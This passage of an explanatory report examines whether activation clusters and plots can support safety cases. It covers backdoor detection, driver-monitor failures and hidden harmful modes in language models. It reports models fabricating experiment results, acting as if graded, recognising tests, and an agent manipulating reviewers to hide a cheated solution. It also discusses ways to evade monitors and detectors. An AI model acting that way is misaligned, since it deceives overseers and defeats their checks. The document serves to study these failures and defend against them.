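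People can also check the suspect cluster by looking at what it contains. In a class that should have contained only speed limit signs, the average of the cluster's images showed a stop sign with a note stuck to it. In the film reviews, the most common words in the smaller cluster included the attacker's signature, as well as "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews. After finding the poisoned digits, Chen and colleagues corrected their labels and continued training. This removed most of the backdoor's effect in 14 passes through the relabelled images, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes through the full data.

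These results are strong for the simple attacks of 2018, but *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that attackers can make tampered examples hard to separate from clean ones in the activations. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the silhouette version on triggers found in networks that nobody had poisoned. The scores of clean sets and sets containing triggers overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher. Detecting these triggers is a different problem from finding poisoned training data, so the overlap doesn't overturn the original results. But it shows that a high silhouette score is weak evidence of a backdoor, and that a low score is no reason to call a network clean.

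## Clusters and projections in safety arguments

Some carmakers and AI developers use a safety case to defend their decision that a system is safe enough to release. A cluster or a plot can be useful in a safety case, but how useful depends on the exact wording of the claim it supports.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three kinds of parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is a fact that people can trust, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a carmaker claims that its driver monitor detects closed eyes at night. The evidence might be that the monitor detected them in 1,990 of 2,000 night-time images, and the argument might be that those images resemble what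 the camera will see on the road.

A defeater is a reason to doubt one of these steps. If none of the 2,000 images shows a driver with glasses, the test result is still correct but no longer supports the claim. The carmaker can test drivers with glasses, change the monitor or limit the claim to drivers without them. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend giving outsiders the explicit job of finding defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

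Barrett and colleagues also show how quickly small doubts add up. They examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader needed 99.3% confidence in each part, since $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. The five claims between a plot and a model's behaviour must also all hold. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only 59% sure of them all, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might increase confidence in it.

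### Internal evidence in published frameworks

Frameworks for safety cases mostly treat evidence from inside a model as supporting evidence. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) lists four categories of safety evidence for cars: measured failure rates, tests for specific weaknesses, safeguards that work during operation, and improvements to the design. Burton places heatmaps and other ways of looking inside a network among the tests for weaknesses, and warns that they may not directly measure anything that leads to errors, though they can increase confidence in other analyses.

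*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) considers how a developer could argue that an advanced AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The developer could argue that the system is incapable of causing one, that control measures would stop it, that the system is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Evidence from a model's internals can support the arguments about control and trustworthiness, and the paper rates each use.

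| What the internal evidence has to show | Practicality | Maximum strength | Works for very powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers would catch dangerous reasoning in time | Weak to moderate | Strong | Strong |
| The model isn't behaving well merely to wait for a chance to misbehave | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

The low ratings for practicality date from March 2024, when Clymer and colleagues thought that the available tools gave only "a hazy understanding" of a model's reasoning. The tools have improved since then, but Clymer and colleagues also objected that the argument requires that no dangerous reasoning occur anywhere in the model. Any tool may be too coarse to detect such reasoning, and a two-dimensional projection is very coarse.

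Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence into seven families: tests of behaviour, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proofs, data from real use, and mechanistic evidence, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal workings. Only six studies explicitly used mechanistic evidence, while about 40 used tests of behaviour. These counts measure how often each kind of evidence was used up to August 2025, when the search ended, not how good it is. They also found that many safety cases don't say how independent or reproducible their evidence is. This information matters a lot for plots with many adjustable settings.

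### How Anthropic has used internal evidence

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used clusters in a September 2026 report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes the following procedure:

1. Take transcripts that monitoring of the model's behaviour had flagged as concerning.
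2. Use a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to turn the activation vector at a token into a description in English.
3. Have a Claude model look for places where the descriptions differ from what the tested model wrote.
4. Have Claude cluster these findings into patterns of behaviour, and have people review the clusters.

This gave ten patterns. In one, the model reported an experiment it had not run. After rewriting the computer opponent in a game, it said that the new version won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The NLA descriptions at those words indicated that the model internally represented the experiment as invented. In another, the model acted as if a hidden grader were checking its work. It gave good advice during a long simulated conversation with a dependent user. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the descriptions presented the conversation as a scoring exercise.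 Anthropic did not consider any of the ten patterns a sign of significant misalignment.

These clusters group written findings, not activation vectors, so they depend on the descriptions being accurate. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues (2026) train an NLA to produce descriptions from which a second network can reconstruct the activations. This training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their case studies in other ways, such as varying the prompts and inspecting the training data.

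The choice of transcripts limits the evidence further, because monitoring had already flagged all of them. The clusters therefore can't show how common the patterns are or reveal hazards that the monitoring missed. The activations also all came from an early snapshot of the model, and later training may have changed the patterns. The clusters are useful for explaining known incidents, but they are weak support for any general claim about the released model.

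Anthropic has also used internal evidence without clustering it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested, to see how its behaviour changed. For Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, Anthropic monitored activations in reinforcement learning transcripts on a large scale. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of that work, the company used a sparse autoencoder whose features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

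Such features can help explain why a model did something. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In one incident, an AI agent thought about human reviewers while widening a confidence interval to make a solution it had reached by cheating "look plausible". The "strategic manipulation" features were active, which is evidence against an innocent mistake. But according to the summary, METR acknowledged that detection methods could be overfitted and that monitoring had predictable gaps.

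Anthropic's risk reports use such findings in larger arguments. The February *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case about sabotage as numbered claims, and the claim about alignment includes a finding of no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". It is much harder to support a claim that such goals are absent than a claim that a model fabricated a result. The April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also considers whether training could have spoiled the evidence. For example, if developers train a model until a detector stops raising alarms, the model may have learned to avoid the detector rather than the behaviour.

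METR has reviewed several of these reports. Anthropic says that METR and an internal team both agreed with the level of risk in a 2025 pilot report but doubted some of its reasoning and evidence. For a later report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that were missing from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. In its more critical *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that this part of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the small sample and coarse questions of a survey about how people used the model, so they are not an assessment of internal evidence. To examine an argument based on clusters this closely, outsiders would need the prompts, the activations and the plots that the developer left out.

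### Finding a hazard and ruling one out

Engineers can use a cluster to find a hazard even if they don't fully trust it. When Fahmy and colleagues clustered the failures of a gaze detector, one cluster contained closed eyes, which the network had no category for. The engineers could then add the category and test the new network on closed eyes. If the cluster had been meaningless, they would have wasted some time on an unnecessary test. After the fix, the safety case can use the test results as evidence instead of the cluster.

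A cluster also doesn't show how serious a hazard is. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a system that detects children left in cars and mistakes a bag in a child seat for a child, causing false alarms that are annoying but not dangerous. But a network that misjudges where the driver is looking may fail to notice that the driver isn't watching the road. To distinguish these cases, engineers need to know how the whole car uses the network's output.

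Using the absence of a cluster to rule out a hazard is much riskier. The inputs may not have triggered the hazard, or the method may have failed to show it. Such a mistake also tends to go unnoticed, because nobody runs a further test.

A calculation with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful mode. If it does, the analysis has a 20% chance of showing a suspicious cluster. If it doesn't, the chance of a suspicious cluster is 2%. By Bayes' rule,

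$P(\text{mode} \mid \text{cluster}) = \dfrac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.53$

$P(\text{mode} \mid \text{no cluster}) = \dfrac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.98} \approx 0.08$

Finding a cluster raises the probability of a hidden mode from 10% to 53%, which easily justifies an investigation. Finding none lowers it only to 8%. If the analysis detected 95% of hidden modes, finding none would lower it to about 0.6%, so a developer who wants to use a negative result as evidence has to show how often the method detects hidden modes.

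### "All failure scenarios of this driver monitor are known"

Suppose a carmaker is building a safety argument for a network that watches drivers' faces. Its engineers ran the network on 50,000 test images, clustered the 1,000 it got wrong and looked at five from each cluster. They identified 12 causes of error, including sunglasses and turned heads. The carmaker argues that every scenario in which the network fails forms its own cluster, and that engineers can recognise the cause by looking at the images.

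There are at least five defeaters:

- **The test images may not include the scenario.** If it occurs in one of every 50,000 images on the road, a random test set of that size has a 37% chance of containing no example. A failure that never happens in testing can't form a cluster.
- **The clustering may miss the scenario.** Even the best of the 99 pipelines that Attaoui and colleagues compared did not find every cause that the researchers had planted.
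- **The engineers may misread a cluster.** *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) warns that people who inspect large sets of failures can overlook some causes. They can also name the wrong one. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* suggests a hidden eye as a plausible cause of one cluster of head-pose failures. To confirm it, engineers would have to cover an eye in images that the network handles correctly.
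- **The network is only one part of the car.** Attaoui and colleagues tested networks in isolation and left tests of complete systems to future work. Clusters of images won't reveal a loose camera or an alarm that is too quiet.
- **Conditions change.** Burton points out that nobody can fully describe the inputs that a system as complex as a self-driving car will meet. A driver monitor has a similar problem if a new style of glasses becomes popular after the tests.

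Better clustering would help only with the second defeater and perhaps the third. The carmaker should therefore drop the word "all" and make narrower claims. It could claim that the monitor fails in 12 named scenarios, that retraining or another sensor has reduced each risk to a stated level, and that failures from other causes are rarer than a stated rate.

The carmaker can also estimate what share of future failures will have a cause it has not yet seen. Suppose engineers collect 500 failures at random from ordinary driving, sort them by cause, and find that ten causes appear exactly once. Under the Good-Turing method, a standard statistical technique, the estimated share is about 10/500, or 2%. This assumes that driving conditions stay the same and that the engineers sorted the failures correctly. Splitting one cause into many tiny clusters would make the estimate too high, while merging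 rare causes would make it too low.

Some unknown failures will remain, so the safety case also needs safeguards that work even when the cause of a failure is unknown. Burton's examples for other driving systems include a detector for unusual inputs and a second calculation from different sensor data. A driver monitor could similarly use steering wheel signals.

### "This language model has no hidden harmful mode"

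A hidden harmful mode is harmful behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, such as when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Suppose a developer samples 3,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and finds no harmful answers. A projection of the activations also shows no separate group. The developer argues that a harmful mode would have appeared in the answers or the plot.

The answers do support a numerical limit. If a share $p$ of inputs leads to a harmful answer, the chance that $n$ independent random inputs produce none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

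$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that harmful answers occur for at most about 0.1% of inputs. This limit is approximately $3/n$.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, discuss the assumptions behind such calculations. The tests must be independent, the system must stay the same, and the mix of inputs must match the mix in actual use. The 0.1% limit therefore applies only to the kind of use from which the prompts came and does not extend to a new group of customers or an updated model.

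Choosing more dangerous prompts doesn't solve this problem. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) distinguish tests that look for as many failures as possible from tests that estimate reliability. Prompts written to provoke a model are better for finding a hidden mode, but they don't give a failure rate for it because they aren't a random sample of ordinary use. A developer needs both kinds of test and should report them separately.

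Even if all the assumptions hold, the claim about hidden modes has serious defeaters:

- **The limit is too weak for a popular service.** A rate of 0.1% would allow 10,000 harmful answers a day if the model receives 10 million requests. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million random inputs without a harmful answer.
- **Attackers don't choose inputs at random.** A secret phrase might never occur in ordinary use but work every time for someone who knows it.
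- **The judge may miss harmful answers.** If the person or program checking the answers recognises only half of the harmful ones, the limit doubles to 0.2%.
- **The model may recognise the test.** Anthropic found cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 internally represented a situation as an evaluation without saying so. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would make the measured rate too low.

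The plot doesn't remove any of these doubts. If three of the 3,000 prompts triggered the mode, a clustering algorithm with a minimum cluster size of five could not put them in a cluster of their own. t-SNE or UMAP might place them among ordinary prompts, and the mode might depend on a feature with too little variance to appear in a PCA plot. If no prompt triggered the mode, the activations might contain no sign of it.

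The 0.1% limit for answers also doesn't apply to clusters. To calculate a limit from finding no suspicious cluster, the developer would have to know how often the method reveals an active mode. The developer could estimate this by training a hidden mode into several copies of the model and seeing whether analysts who don't know the trigger can find it. Clymer and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which developers try to fine-tune a model to evade their interpretability tools. A method that fails either test deserves little weight. Passing is encouraging, but a mode that arises by itself may look different from a planted one.

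The developer could honestly claim that this version of the model gives harmful answers to less than about 0.1% of ordinary requests, at 95% confidence, and that a search for hidden modes found none. The developer should also report how often the search finds hidden modes that were deliberately planted. These claims are much weaker than the original, so the developer also needs safeguards that would limit the damage if a hidden mode exists.

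### The case for and against including internal evidence

The best reason to include internal evidence is that it doesn't depend entirely on what a model writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, argues that safety measures based on behaviour may fail against a deceptive model. In the small example of the invented game results, a reader who saw only the answer might have believed that the tests took place, but the NLA descriptions gave a reason to check.

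This independence is less useful if the two kinds of evidence miss the same hazards. Suppose tests of behaviour miss 10% of hazards and internal checks miss 50%. If the misses are unrelated, together they miss only 5%. But if both use the same prompts, both miss any hazard that those prompts don't trigger, and adding the internal checks may help very little. Developers who want independent evidence should therefore use different inputs as well as a different method.

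Internal evidence can also give an early warning. In some of the episodes in Anthropic's system card, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the NLA descriptions suggested that it had already decided to take it. A monitor that detected this could alert someone before the model acted. Developers could also watch for new clusters of activations during training and investigate them before release. Clusters are better suited to early warning than to proving that a model is safe, because an early-warning system can tolerate some false alarms.

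Knowing what a model represents may not help anyone correct it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found that language models could have nearly perfect internal knowledge but act on it only partly, and that current methods for changing their internals did not reliably fix the errors. It concludes that oversight based on internal evidence gives weaker guarantees than people commonly assume. A safety case that relies on spotting and correcting bad states during use must therefore show that the correction works, and successful steering on a few behaviours isn't enough to show this.

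Barez and colleagues also warn that a partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. The danger is greater with plots, because a clean picture is persuasive and a decision-maker may not know how many settings the researcher tried. Clymer and colleagues add that a capable model might reason about something dangerous in indirect ways that the tools don't detect. Internal analysis also takes time that developers could spend on other safety work.

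These objections are good reasons not to let a safety case depend on a cluster, but much weaker reasons to leave suspicious clusters out. A developer who reports only reassuring internal evidence gives reviewers a biased sample. It makes sense to include suspicious findings, even uncertain ones, along with the tests that followed, and to give reassuring findings weight only if the developer has measured how often the method misses a real problem.

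### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can use the five claims to find the weakest step in an argument. The questions to ask depend on whether the developer reports a cluster or the absence of one.

| Claim | If the developer reports a cluster | If the developer reports no cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The groups appear in the plot | How many layers, settings and random seeds did the developer try, and how many of the plots showed these groups? | How many inputs would have to trigger the hazard before a group became visible? |
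| 2. The groups exist in the full space | How far apart are the groups in the full space, and does the answer change with the distance measure? | Did the developer search the full space for small groups, isolated points and features with little variance? |
| 3. Training produced them | Do matched prompts, word counts or networks with random weights give the same groups? | When someone trained a hidden mode into a copy of the model, did the method find it? |
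| 4. The network's output depends on them | What happens to the output when the developer removes or replaces these activations? | Which parts of the model's behaviour do the known features fail to explain? |
| 5. The dependence holds on new inputs | Does the effect remain in the released model, with reworded prompts, other languages and deliberate attacks? | How did the developer choose the inputs, and which kinds of real use do they leave out? |
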